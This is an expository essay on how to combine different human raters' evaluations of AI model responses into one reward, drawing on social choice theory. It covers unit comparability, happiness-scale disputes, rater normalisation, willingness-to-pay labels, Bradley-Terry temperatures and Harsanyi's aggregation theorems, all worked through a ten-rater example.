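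Under independence, the rule can use only two numbers per rater when it ranks a pair of responses. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, rater 9's scores for A and B are −1 and 0.5, and multiplying them by 66⅔ and then adding 66⅔ gives 0 and 100. Cardinal non-comparability permits that change, so only the direction of rater 9's gap can affect the result, not its size. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) give the general argument in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, state more briefly that comparing one person's gains isn't useful without at least three measurements.

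Requiring equal treatment of raters leads to a contradiction even faster. Suppose there are two raters and three responses. X gives the raters utilities of 1 and 0, Y gives them 0 and 1, and Z gives them 2 and 0.5. X and Y must tie, since they differ only in which rater gets which utility. If utilities can't be compared between raters, only each rater's order of preference counts. The first rater prefers both X and Z to Y, and the second prefers Y to both, so Z must also tie with Y, and therefore with X. But both raters prefer Z to X, so weak Pareto requires ranking Z above X.

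One way out is to give up independence. Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026) do this in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* for a problem with a similar structure, in which a grid operator must decide whose solar panels to turn down when the local network is full. Their rule compares each household's outcome with two reference points, a guaranteed minimum and the best result that household could get, and maximises the smallest relative gain. It needs no common unit and doesn't assume that a kilowatt has the same value for every household, but the result depends on the reference points, and that choice has to be justified. The other way out is to allow some comparison between people, which is what the average does.

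### Deriving the sum from unit comparability

d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that the utilitarian sum is the only rule that meets four conditions, given at least three options and a consistent ranking for all possible utilities. The conditions are independence, anonymity (swapping the names of raters changes nothing), strong Pareto (a response that is better for someone and worse for no one ranks higher), and invariance under the changes that unit comparability permits. Without anonymity, as Roberts explains, the conditions lead to weighted sums, in which some people may count for more than others.

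Two raters are enough to show how the proof works. Suppose response X gives them utilities of −1 and 1, and response Y gives them 0 and 0, so the totals are equal. Under unit comparability, adding a separate constant to each rater's utilities doesn't change the ranking. Adding 1 to both of the first rater's utilities turns X into (0, 1) and Y into (1, 0). These are the same two numbers in a different order, so the responses tie by anonymity, and so do the originals. With more raters, the proof alternates between sorting each response's utilities and shifting each rater's by a constant until they are all zero, which shows that any two responses with equal totals tie. If X has the larger total, the proof lowers one rater's utility for X until the totals match. The lowered version ties with Y, and X beats the lowered version by strong Pareto, so X beats Y.

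Each condition in this argument for the average seems mild, but the argument relies heavily on the invariance condition, which is open to a serious objection. Nebel (2023) argues in *Ethics without numbers* that Sen's framework cannot distinguish a real change in people's welfare from a change in the unit of measurement. If every utility doubles, everyone may be twice as well off, or someone may have halved the unit, and the rule has to treat the two cases alike. Sen noticed this problem in 1977.

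To apply the objection to rater 9, suppose this rater is seriously ill, and so worse off by 10 whatever the model answers. The invariance condition forbids that fact from affecting how A and B rank. This would be harmless if the 10 reflected only an arbitrary choice of scale, but here it reflects a person's illness, and ignoring it amounts to the moral view that people who are badly off have no special claim. d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledged that the sum's indifference to how utility is distributed is built into the condition. Nebel also cites the philosopher Isaac Levi's warning that a rule's invariance does not show what its supporters believe about measurement. Someone can think that welfare levels are perfectly comparable and still accept the condition because they believe levels shouldn't matter.

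Doubling the scores of raters 9 and 10 is ambiguous in the same way. A utilitarian should want the verdict to change if the two really have twice as much at stake, but not if someone has merely written their utilities in smaller units. Their labels would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the rater distribution which one holds.

Maskin's *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* (1978) derives the sum without ruling out comparisons of people's levels. It allows full comparability and adds continuity and separability, two conditions that also appear in Macé's derivation of range voting. The result then depends on separability, which anyone who cares how benefits are spread has a reason to reject. Still, the alternatives are few. Blackorby and Bossert report a theorem by Deschamps and Gevers that replaces continuity with a weak requirement of equity. For three or more people, the rule must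 then either follow the sum wherever the totals differ or be leximin, which ranks outcomes by the worst-off person and breaks ties by the next worst-off.

### Categories that are only ordered

Suppose a developer is confident that the labels mean the same thing to every rater but knows only their order. Some comparisons of averages are still safe. Number the distinct levels from the bottom up and call the distance from one level to the next a step. The average score of a response is then

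lowest score + Σ (size of step) × (share of raters at or above the top of that step).

The difference between two responses' averages is a sum of steps, each multiplied by a difference in shares. If none of the differences in shares is negative and at least one is positive, the sizes of the steps cannot change which response has the higher average. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance, and it explains why A beat C under every score table with the same order. If any difference is negative, making its step large enough reverses the result. So two different distributions rank the same way under every increasing score table exactly when one dominates the other.

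For A and B, two steps matter. All ten raters put B at "neutral helpful" or better, compared with eight for A, but eight put A at "helpful" and none put B there. A's lead is therefore

0.8 × (step from neutral to helpful) − 0.2 × (step from not helpful to neutral).

With steps of 0.5 and 1.5, A's lead is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. If the ends stay at −1 and 1 but "neutral helpful" rises to 0.6, the lead is zero, and above 0.6 B is ahead. A therefore wins only if "neutral helpful" lies less than 80% of the way from "not helpful" to "helpful", and Li and colleagues placed it at 75%.

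Dominance still relies on a shared scale. A beats C without one only because raters 9 and 10, who dislike A, dislike C even more. If the raters who found A unhelpful had been 1 and 2 instead, A's distribution would be the same and would still dominate C's. But those two raters would prefer C, and A would lose if their units were more than four times as large as everyone else's. A system that keeps only the share of raters in each category, as Li and colleagues' does, cannot distinguish the two situations.

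### The dispute over happiness scales

Economists who study happiness have debated this at length. In surveys, people report whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy", and researchers average the answers to compare countries, or married and single people. Bond and Lang (2016), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argue that such data can almost never show which of two groups is happier on average.

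Bond and Lang also object that each label covers a range of feeling, so even dominance on the labels does not establish which group is happier on average. In one of their examples, 20% of the first group are very happy, 60% pretty happy and 20% not too happy, compared with 28%, 53% and 19% of the second. The second group dominates on the labels. Now assume that happiness follows a normal curve in each group, and set the boundaries between the labels at 0 and 1. The second group has a higher mean (0.60 against 0.50) but also a wider spread (0.68 against 0.59), so its least happy people are less happy than their counterparts in the first. Stretching the lower end of the scale far enough therefore gives the first group the higher average. Bond and Lang prove that such a reversal is always possible for normal curves, and for many others, unless the two spreads are exactly equal.

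Without assumptions about the shape of the curves, Bond and Lang (2018) will call one group happier on a three-label scale only if it has nobody in the lowest category, the other group has nobody in the highest, and its share in the highest is at least as large as the other group's share in the middle. By that standard even A's lead over C is uncertain, because six raters put C in the top category and might like it far more than anyone likes A. Assuming a normal curve doesn't help with a response like A, which has eight raters at the top, two at the bottom and none in the middle. A normal curve can fit those ratings only if its spread is infinite.

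Bond and Lang then examined nine well-known findings and found none that held without an assumption about the distribution of happiness. In American data, for example, average happiness falls slightly as national income per head rises if happiness is normally distributed. With enough left skew it rises instead, though much more skew is needed for the rise to be statistically significant. Where the data allowed, they also tested whether different groups turned feelings into labels in the same way, and rejected this every time. That is evidence against a shared scale, but the test assumes that happiness follows a normal or lognormal distribution, so a rejection could also mean that this assumption was wrong.

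Kaiser and Vendrik (2021) reply in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?* that a reversal can be possible without being plausible. They present evidence that people use response scales roughly linearly, so equal steps on the scale stand for roughly equal differences in feeling. They also show that a reversal requires a factor such as income to have different effects at different points of the happiness distribution, and they derive a simple test for whether new scores could produce one. In German survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they examined.

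The disagreement is mostly about how much a researcher may assume. Bond and Lang are right that the labels alone do not determine the averages. Kaiser and Vendrik are also right that a researcher can rule out strange scales, so a finding that only a strange scale would reverse is reasonably safe. By that more lenient standard, B's lead over C holds up fairly well. To reverse it, "Neutral helpful, harmless" would have to fall below 60% of the way from the worst category to the best, and Li and colleagues put it at 87.5%. A's lead over B does not hold up, because moving one score from 0.5 to 0.61 is enough to reverse it, and 0.61 is not a strange score.

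If raters used the scale linearly, with evenly spaced labels, A's lead would grow to 0.6, but the score table would then be wrong. It's also unclear whether findings about happiness surveys apply to people who grade a chatbot's answers with labels like "neutral helpful".

A developer can avoid this dispute by saying that the scores express its own priorities and measure nothing about the raters. It can decide to penalize an unhelpful answer four times as heavily as an adequate one, just as a teacher decides how many marks to take off for a mistake. Bond and Lang's objection then no longer applies, because the scores aren't estimates of a hidden quantity. But the developer can no longer use the expected reward as evidence that one response leaves people better off than another.

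### Which rule needs which comparison

Other rules require different information about raters, and some require less. Most of the table's entries follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Blackorby and Bossert. The entry for the Nash product, which multiplies together everyone's gains over a zero point, follows Matt and colleagues.

| Rule | What must be comparable between raters | Further requirement or cost |
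| --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed rater decides | Nothing | Everyone else's interests count for nothing |
| Majority rule | Nothing | Majorities can run in a circle |
| Borda count | Nothing | Other responses can change how two responses rank |
| Utilitarian sum (the average) | Gains and losses | Levels of welfare have no influence |
| Maximin and leximin | Who is worse off | The sizes of gains have no influence |
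| Fewest raters below a set line | Who is above or below the line | Someone must set the line and a way to break ties |
| Nash product | Nothing, once each rater has a zero point | Someone must choose the zero point |
| Sum of square roots of utility | Levels, gains and a common zero | Utilities cannot be negative |

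## Attempts to give raters a common scale

The average needs rater 9's loss and rater 1's gain in the same unit, and so far only the score table has supplied one. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could supply such a unit. Watching two people choose shows what each prefers, but nothing they do shows whose satisfaction is greater. Robbins concluded that such comparisons are value judgements, which economists could still make as long as they didn't present them as science. According to *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026), most economists now agree that any systematic method of comparing people needs a normative judgement from outside.

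John Harsanyi and Amartya Sen thought this doubt went too far, because some comparisons are obvious, such as the one between Nero's gain and the other Romans' loss. Harsanyi relied on our ability to imagine being another person, with that person's tastes. This method gives a single answer only if everyone who uses it reaches the same one, and *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that critics have often disputed that assumption. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970), Sen required only partial comparability. Even a loose limit on how much raters' units differ would keep B ahead of C.

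### Labels with fixed meanings

The simplest approach, used by Li and colleagues, is to define the categories in words and assume that every rater applies them alike. If "not helpful, harmless" represents the same loss for everyone, the scores can be averaged directly.

Rating data give some reason to doubt this. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed grades that OpenAI's researchers had collected to compare methods of summarising news articles. Fifteen trained raters had graded summaries from 1 to 7 on four criteria, such as accuracy and coherence. The reanalysis used a model from educational testing, which explains the odds that a rater gives grade k rather than the grade below it:

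log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality of the summary − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − the rater's own threshold for grade k.

Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also tended to score near the middle of the scale. Correcting for these habits changed the ranking of the summarising methods.

Differences in severity cancel out when the same people rate every response, but a rater who keeps to the middle of the scale has less influence on the average because their scores differ less between responses. Some corrections remove only the differences in severity. In *IKIWISI* (2025), a user study of a tool for checking models that interpret images, some participants rated generously and others stayed within a narrow range. The researchers subtracted each participant's mean and then rescaled all the ratings together to run from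 0 to 1. The rescaling stretched everyone's ratings by the same factor, so participants with a narrow range still had less influence on the average.

Language-model users show similar habits. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people rate responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see. The scores bunched at the two ends and at 50, the slider's starting position. People also differed in how much of the scale they used, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledged that such scores are harder to compare between people than rankings. But the participants wrote their own prompts and saw different models, so someone with high scores may simply have received better answers.

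Simulated raters don't solve the problem either. Sachdeva and Boudol (*Rating the Raters*, 2026) compared nine language models with human raters of hate speech and found systematic differences in how severely they rated and how they used the rating scale. Li and colleagues got their labels from a language model, so their simulated crowd may have had rating habits that no human crowd shares.

Training can help raters use a common scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that companies that score school essays use large pools of well-trained graders, and some research finds few large differences of this kind among them. Survey researchers use anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions that every respondent grades. If one person grades a description lower than others do, the researchers infer that this person has a stricter scale and adjust the person's other answers. A developer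 could make the same adjustment by having every rater grade a few reference responses.

These methods can give a label the same meaning for everyone, but they can't establish that an unhelpful answer is as bad for rater 9 as it is for rater 1. Rater 9 might grade a reference response lower because it would have served them worse. The adjustment would then remove a difference in welfare that the average is supposed to count. The evidence that people use scales roughly linearly is similarly limited, because it concerns whether steps on the scale are equal for one person, not whether they are equal across people.

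### Normalising each rater

Another option is to accept that raters use different units and rescale their scores afterwards. Range normalisation sets each rater's worst response to 0 and their best to 1. Variance normalisation subtracts each rater's mean and divides by their standard deviation, so that everyone's scores are equally spread out. Kirk and colleagues computed variance-normalised scores for their participants. Both methods assume that every rater has the same amount at stake, whether that is measured by the gap between their best and worst responses or by the standard deviation of their scores.

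Rater 1 gave A, B and C scores of 1, 0.5 and 1, with a range of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.24. Rater 9 gave them −1, 0.5 and −3, with a range of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.43. The table shows all ten raters, and each cell lists the numbers for A, B and C in that order.

| Raters | Original scores | Range-normalised | Variance-normalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–6 | 1, 0.5, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.71, −1.41, 0.71 |
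| 7–8 | 1, 0.5, −3 | 1, 0.88, 0 | 0.84, 0.56, −1.40 |
| 9–10 | −1, 0.5, −3 | 0.57, 1, 0 | 0.12, 1.16, −1.28 |
| Average | 0.6, 0.5, −0.6 | 0.91, 0.38, 0.60 | 0.62, −0.50, −0.11 |

Judging by the labels, rater 1 cares little which response the model gives and rater 9 cares a lot. Range normalisation makes one point of rater 1's original score count seven times as much as one point of rater 9's, and variance normalisation makes it count about six times as much. Under both methods C overtakes B, because six raters with a mild preference for C now outweigh four who found it unhelpful and harmful.

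The first method has a theoretical basis in *Relative Utilitarianism*, where Dhillon and Mertens (1999) studied the rule that normalises everyone's utilities to between 0 and 1 and adds them up. They measured utility by choices between gambles, so rater 9's 0.57 for A would mean that this rater is indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble with a 57% chance of B and a 43% chance of C. They proved that this rule, relative utilitarianism, is the only one that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions. The main change is to independence, which now allows the group's ranking to depend on how strongly people prefer one option to another. *Dhillon & Mertens's characterization of (normalized) range voting*, a web page that lists the conditions in plain language, calls them extremely weak, though its author admits to not having fully digested the proof.

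Dhillon and Mertens accept that the ranking of two options must then depend on other options, because people reveal how strongly they prefer one to the other only by comparing both with something else. This is awkward with language models, which can produce countless responses to one prompt. Suppose the developer adds a response D that all ten raters call unhelpful and harmful. Raters 1 to 6 now have a range of 4 instead of 0.5, so their normalised score for B rises from 0 to 0.88. B's average rises from 0.38 to 0.90, while A stays at 0.91 and C at 0.60. B is ahead of C again, although no rater changed a label. If the developer also added a response that everyone put in the top category, all ten raters would have the same range, and normalisation would reproduce the original average on a different scale.

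Treating raters equally doesn't require the 0-to-1 scale either. Marchant, in *Utilitarianism without individual utilities*, characterises a family of rules that add up utilities and treat people equally. Relative utilitarianism is one of them. Another gives each person a scale from 0 to the number of levels they distinguish. Rater 1, who ranks A and C equally, would get a scale from 0 to 2, and rater 9 a scale from 0 to 3. C would then lead B by only 1.20 to 1.13. Marchant also notes that these rules implicitly compare people's utilities, because two people with the same preferences always get the same utility differences, even if one has far more at stake. Raters 1 and 2 gave identical labels, so no normalisation can show that rater 2, for example, is about to act on the answer.

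Variance normalisation discourages exaggeration a little. Under range normalisation, rater 7 could falsely put B in the worst category and widen A's lead over B on their own scale from 0.125 to 1, without shrinking A's lead over C. Under variance normalisation, the same lie would shrink A's lead over C from 2.25 to 2.12.

### Willingness to pay

Money looks like a unit people already share. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one, for more than 25,000 pairs of responses. They mainly wanted to learn which improvements matter most, rather than to compare people, because a corrected medical error and a nicer turn of phrase each count as one win in a plain choice. They proved that choices alone cannot always identify the best model. Two sets of preferences can have the same better response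 for every prompt but give the prompts different weights, so the choice data are identical even though the best model differs.

For each pair, write w for the stated payment to move from response y to response y′. Whitfill and Slocum chose the reward r to minimise the sum over all pairs of

(r(y′) − r(y) − w)².

The payments were hypothetical, and treating them as measures of utility differences assumes that each extra dollar adds the same amount of utility whichever response the person gets.

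Whitfill and Slocum compared a version of their payment-based method with direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on plain choices without a separate reward model. In one experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say directly which model they preferred. Over 401 cases, payments led to the preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for plain choices. In a full training run, the two methods picked the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%), but the payment method did better when larger payments counted for more (56.7% to 52.8%). On the Arena-Hard benchmark, it won 5.9% of contests against GPT-4, compared with 3.8% for plain choices. It did worse where the responses differed only in style. Stated payments therefore seem to carry information about which differences matter to a labeler.

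Payments are harder to compare between people, because a payment equals the person's gain divided by what a dollar is worth to that person, and a dollar is usually worth less to someone rich. Suppose the score table measures welfare correctly and a dollar is worth 0.1 to every rater. Raters 1 to 8 would each pay $5 to get A instead of B, and raters 9 and 10 would each pay $15 to get B instead of A, so A wins by $40 to $30. If raters 9 and 10 were richer, and a dollar were worth half as much to them, they would each pay $30 and B would win by $60 to $40, although nobody's interests would have changed. If they were poorer than the others, they would have less influence.

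Whitfill and Slocum avoid this objection by stating that they treat the labels as evidence of what the developer prefers, not as different people's preferences to be combined. They still had to pool five labelers, so they divided each labeler's payments by that labeler's standard deviation. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying the reward by a positive constant leaves the preference it represents unchanged. But the theorem covers a single constant applied to the whole reward, and using a different constant for each labeler changes how much each one counts.

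Dividing each rater's payments by their standard deviation removes the effect of wealth. If someone's payments all double because they are rich, the standard deviation doubles too. But payments also double if someone has twice as much at stake, and the division removes that difference as well. The method is then variance normalisation with prices. Whitfill and Slocum suggest a variant for future work that gives every rater the same fixed budget. It has a similar drawback, because someone who cares little about the answers gets as much to spend as someone who cares a great deal.

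### A theory of common units

Caradonna and Raines ask when a group's utilities could share a unit at all. For them, a unit is a standard change to the state of the world, such as one more apple for everybody. Write φₜ(x) for state x after t units of this change. A person's utility function u is measured in that unit if

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every state x and every feasible t. The group's utilities are comparable if a single φ works for everyone. In effect, there has to be some change that raises each person's utility by the same amount, wherever they start.

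The theory needs states that vary smoothly. Policies that mix A, B and C meet this requirement because the probability of each response can change gradually, but the three responses on their own do not. Suppose each rater's scores are their utilities. Raters 7 and 9 agree about B and C and differ only about A, so a policy change can benefit them equally only if it leaves A's probability unchanged and shifts probability between B and C. But rater 1 prefers C to B and rater 7 prefers B to C, so no such shift benefits both. By this test, the scores averaged for A, B and C have no common unit.

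Adding response D changes that. All ten raters gave B a score of 0.5 and would give D −3, so moving probability from D to B benefits everyone at the same rate. The theory's second theorem, which covers only groups whose utilities are comparable, now applies. It imposes the same four conditions that d'Aspremont and Gevers used, and the utilitarian sum is again the only rule that satisfies all four. The earlier theorem simply assumed unit comparability, but here the common unit gives a reason for it.

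This supports the average less than it seems to. In the example, the unit exists only because all ten raters gave B and D the same labels and the score table assigns each label one number. Caradonna and Raines say that a planner who treats the utilities as comparable is consistent, not that people who share a unit feel equal amounts of satisfaction.

If all we know is each rater's preferences between policies, we can also choose the unit. We pick a change in the probabilities of A, B and C that benefits all ten raters, then rescale their utilities so that they benefit equally. The ranking of the averages can depend on which change we pick. If we move probability to A, taking equal amounts from B and C, the averages are 0.84 for A, 0.82 for B and −0.13 for C. If we instead take twice as much from C as from B, they are 1.14 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.89 for C, so C ranks above B.

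Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that choosing between units requires further economic or normative reasons. When people's preferences concern gambles, one unit leads to relative utilitarianism and another to the Nash product. A developer therefore can't use the theory alone to decide whether to add utilities or multiply them. The theory also fails for the groups in which people's interests conflict most sharply, because those groups have no common unit. If an eleventh rater's preferences were the exact reverse of rater 1's, for example, no change could benefit both, and rescaling would not help.

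The theory gives a further reason to distrust sums of money. Economists often measure welfare by the income a person would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as they are now. The economist Paul Samuelson warned against adding up such measures. Caradonna and Raines give an example with three households and two tax reforms in which the sum of these money measures is higher under one reform and a sum in a common unit is higher under the other.

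### Equal consistency

Analyses of pairwise choices often contain a unit that nobody has argued for. Extend the Bradley-Terry model so that each rater i has their own utilities uᵢ and a consistency cᵢ:

P(rater i prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−cᵢ(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)))).

The inverse of cᵢ is called the temperature, and a high temperature means erratic choices. Many analyses give all raters the same temperature. This fixes a common unit, because two raters who choose with equal consistency must then have equal utility gaps. In the nineteenth century, the economist Francis Edgeworth similarly proposed counting happiness in the smallest increments a person can perceive.

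With a consistency of 1, rater 1's gap of 0.5 between A and B means choosing A 62% of the time, and rater 9's gap of 1.5 means choosing B 82% of the time. Suppose rater 9 works in a hurry and has a consistency of one third. Rater 9 then chooses B 62% of the time, and an analysis that assumes a common temperature would estimate the gap at 0.5, a third of its true size. The same error for rater 10 would raise A's estimated lead over B from 0.1 to 0.3. The analysis would therefore shift influence from careless raters to careful ones.

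Even when raters are equally careful, how consistently they prefer one response may be a poor measure of how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare two improvements, fixing an obvious spelling error and correcting dangerous medical advice. People would choose the better response almost every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large. Whitfill and Slocum also found that their labelers' payments did not follow a logistic curve, and they count this as evidence against the model. That argument is weaker, because the model describes how often people choose one response over another in a given pair, not how utility gaps are distributed across pairs.

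Some worst-case bounds on how well pairwise training serves a group assume that all raters have the same temperature, so they depend on this way of comparing people. More data of the same kind would not test the assumption. However many times rater 9 chooses between A and B, the choices determine only the product of the rater's consistency and the utility gap, not either one separately.

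## Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities

John Harsanyi, who held that people can compare their lives by imagining being one another, also gave the best-known argument that a group's good is a sum of its members' utilities. He started from how people rank gambles, instead of from a common unit, and asked how a group must rank gambles if its ranking is consistent and respects unanimous agreement. He published one version in 1953 and another in 1955, and researchers who want to train language models on average utility still cite the second.

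### Utilities from gambles

Both versions measure utility by choices between gambles, a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s and that Dhillon and Mertens later used too. If a person's best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0, an outcome in between has a utility of p when the person finds it just as good as a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst.

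*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists four axioms that make this work for any number of outcomes. In them, a "prospect" is a gamble or a certain outcome.

- Completeness: the person can compare any two prospects.
- Transitivity: the person's rankings never run in a circle.
- Independence: adding the same chance of a third prospect to two others does not change which of them is better.
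- Continuity: if x is better than y and y is better than z, some gamble between x and z is better than y, and another is worse.

If a person's preferences satisfy all four, the utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Only the zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, so the utilities are cardinal but not yet comparable between people. A person's choices between gambles also show which differences in utility are larger. As Harsanyi explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), the gain in utility from x to x′ is larger than the gain from y to y′ exactly when the person prefers an even gamble between x′ and y to an even gamble between y′ and x.

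### The impartial observer

The 1953 version imagines an observer who has to choose for the group without knowing which member they will be. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives a formal statement of the argument, which comes to four premises:

1. The observer's preferences satisfy the axioms, including preferences over prospects such as "being rater 9 and getting response B".
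2. For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms.
3. Acceptance: when only one person's situation is in question, the observer ranks prospects as they rank for that person.
4. Equal chance: one option is better for the group exactly when the observer, with an equal chance of being anyone, would prefer it.

Write V(i, y) for the observer's utility of being person i when the model gives response y. With n people and equal chances, the observer values y at

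(1/n) Σ V(i, y).

By acceptance, V(i, y) and person i's own utility u(i, y) rank all gambles the same way, so they can differ only in unit and zero, and V(i, y) = aᵢu(i, y) + bᵢ with aᵢ positive. The constants bᵢ do not depend on the response, so the observer ranks responses by the sum of aᵢu(i, y) over all people.

Suppose the score table gives the observer's utilities. Response A is then a gamble with an 80% chance of a helpful answer and a 20% chance of an unhelpful one, while B is a neutral answer for certain. The observer values each response at its expected reward, 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. So A ranks higher only if the observer would give up a neutral answer for an 80% chance of a helpful one. Li and colleagues' scores imply that the observer would be indifferent between the two if that chance were 75%.

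The equal chances give each person the same weight in the average, but the numbers aᵢ still determine how much each person's gains count, and they depend on how the observer compares being rater 1 with being rater 9. Harsanyi thought the observer could in principle make these comparisons with a single function, because psychological laws would explain why people with different characters get different satisfaction from the same things. He admitted that we know little about those laws and must expect occasional significant errors, particularly about people from very different backgrounds. He also allowed that some comparisons might be impossible. For example, we might be unable to tell whether admirers of a very obscure kind of abstract art really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

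### The aggregation theorem

The 1955 version does without the observer. It has three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of prospects satisfies the axioms.
2. The group's ranking of prospects satisfies them too.
3. Pareto for prospects: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group. If it is also better for someone, it is better for the group.

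It follows that the group ranks prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof for two people goes roughly as follows. Let each person's utility run from 0 to 1, and write V(s, t) for the group's utility when the first person has s and the second has t. Set V(0, 0) to 0 and V(1, 1) to 1.

Compare two even gambles. One leads to (s, t) or (0, 0), and the other to (s, 0) or (0, t). In both, the first person has an even chance of s or 0, and the second an even chance of t or 0. Neither person prefers one gamble to the other, so by Pareto the group doesn't either. The group's utility for a gamble is the average over its outcomes, which gives

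V(s, t) = V(s, 0) + V(0, t).

Now keep the second person at 0. For the first person, a certain utility of s is as good as a gamble with probability s of getting 1 and otherwise 0. The group must agree, so V(s, 0) = s × V(1, 0). The same reasoning for the second person gives V(0, t) = t × V(0, 1). Together these give

V(s, t) = w₁s + w₂t,

where w₁ is V(1, 0) and w₂ is V(0, 1).

This proof assumes that any outcome for one person can occur with any outcome for the other. Responses to a prompt don't meet this assumption, since raters 1 and 2 in the example like and dislike the same ones. The theorem still holds in such cases, but the weights may not be unique. The signs of the weights depend on the version of Pareto. *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, a web page on the result, explains that the strong version above makes every weight positive. Without the second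 sentence of the strong version, some weights could be zero. Harsanyi's original premise covers only cases where everyone is indifferent, and it allows negative weights as well.

Suppose the scores in the example are utilities and the ten weights are positive and add up to 1. Then A beats C whatever the weights are. But B beats A if raters 9 and 10 together have more than a quarter of the weight, and C beats B if raters 1 to 6 together have more than seven eighths. So the theorem determines only the ranking of A and C, the one pair on which no two raters disagree.

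Equal weights need a further premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use impartiality, which holds that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Suppose Ann is at level w and Bob at level v. Swapping their levels must leave the sum unchanged, so

u(Ann, w) + u(Bob, v) = u(Ann, v) + u(Bob, w).

Rearranging this shows that a move from w to v adds the same utility for Ann as for Bob, which gives them a common unit. But the premise makes sense only if we can tell when two people are equally well off, so this argument for equal weights relies on comparing levels of utility between people, even though the sum itself does not.

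Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial person must act as if they could compare people's utilities, even without enough facts to do so objectively, just as a rational person must act as if they had assigned probabilities to uncertain events. This argument doesn't determine which comparison a developer should make, because someone who counts rater 9 twice is also acting as if they had compared utilities.

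### Fair lotteries and unanimous agreement

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility: Comment*, objected to applying the axioms to a group. Suppose two patients, Ann and Bob, have an equal claim to one kidney, and whoever gets it gains 1 unit of utility. The expected sum is 1 whether the kidney goes to Ann, goes to Bob, or is assigned by a coin toss, so the three options tie. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both patients a fair chance. That judgement violates independence, which implies that a gamble between two equally good outcomes is no better than either outcome.

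One reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair toss is different from being passed over, so the toss's outcomes differ from the ones it seemed to mix. This saves the axiom, but someone's utility then has to include the value of fair treatment. Ratings like Li and colleagues' can't capture that value, because the raters label a response without knowing how the system chose it.

Pareto for prospects is also open to dispute. Suppose two people can either have a utility of 0.45 each for certain or toss a coin that gives one of them 1 and the other 0. Both prefer the toss because its expected utility is 0.5, but it is sure to leave them very unequal. Greaves notes that someone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the premise. Greaves attributes to Mongin and d'Aspremont a second objection, that people's tastes deserve deference but their beliefs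 about facts do not. Two raters might both prefer an answer that recommends a risky treatment because both are wrong about the odds.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, defends the premise for a powerful AI that acts on everyone's preferences. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought further.) The post argues that a separate concern for equality could make the AI choose something that every person thinks is worse. But they would agree only before learning how the gamble turns out. In the example above, both people prefer the gamble to getting 0.45 each, yet the gamble leaves one of them with 0. A commenter on the post raises a bargaining problem in which two agents want incompatible things and each has a 30% chance of winning a fight over them. An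 even lottery is better for both than fighting, while giving one of them what it wants leaves the other worse off than fighting would. A group that insists on the lottery for that reason violates the axioms.

### Whether these utilities measure welfare

Even if every premise holds, the utilities summed in the theorem describe choices between gambles. Amartya Sen objected that these need not measure how well off people are, and that the theorem yields "only linearity", not utilitarianism. John Weymark added that the sum depends on how preferences are represented as numbers. Cubing a person's utilities, or applying any other increasing transformation, keeps the same ranking, but the group's utility is then generally no longer a plain sum of the new numbers. Harsanyi also reports a complaint by Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls that such utilities reflect attitudes to gambling, and that these attitudes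 have no moral significance.

The objection could change which response ranks higher. Suppose the scores measure welfare correctly, but each person is cautious and has a gamble-based utility of 1 − exp(−w) at welfare w. The average welfare is still 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, but the average utility is 0.16 for A and 0.39 for B. B would rank higher by Harsanyi's sum of utilities, and A would rank higher by a sum of welfare.

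Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen about the gap but argue that the theorem still connects attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. If everyone has the same utility function and it is a straight line in welfare, the group should maximise total welfare. If the function bends downward, as in the cautious case, the group should give priority to people who are worse off. A utilitarian can close the gap by claiming that it is best for each person to maximise their expected welfare. That claim implies that a safe, moderate life is no better than an even gamble between twice that welfare and none, which many people would deny.

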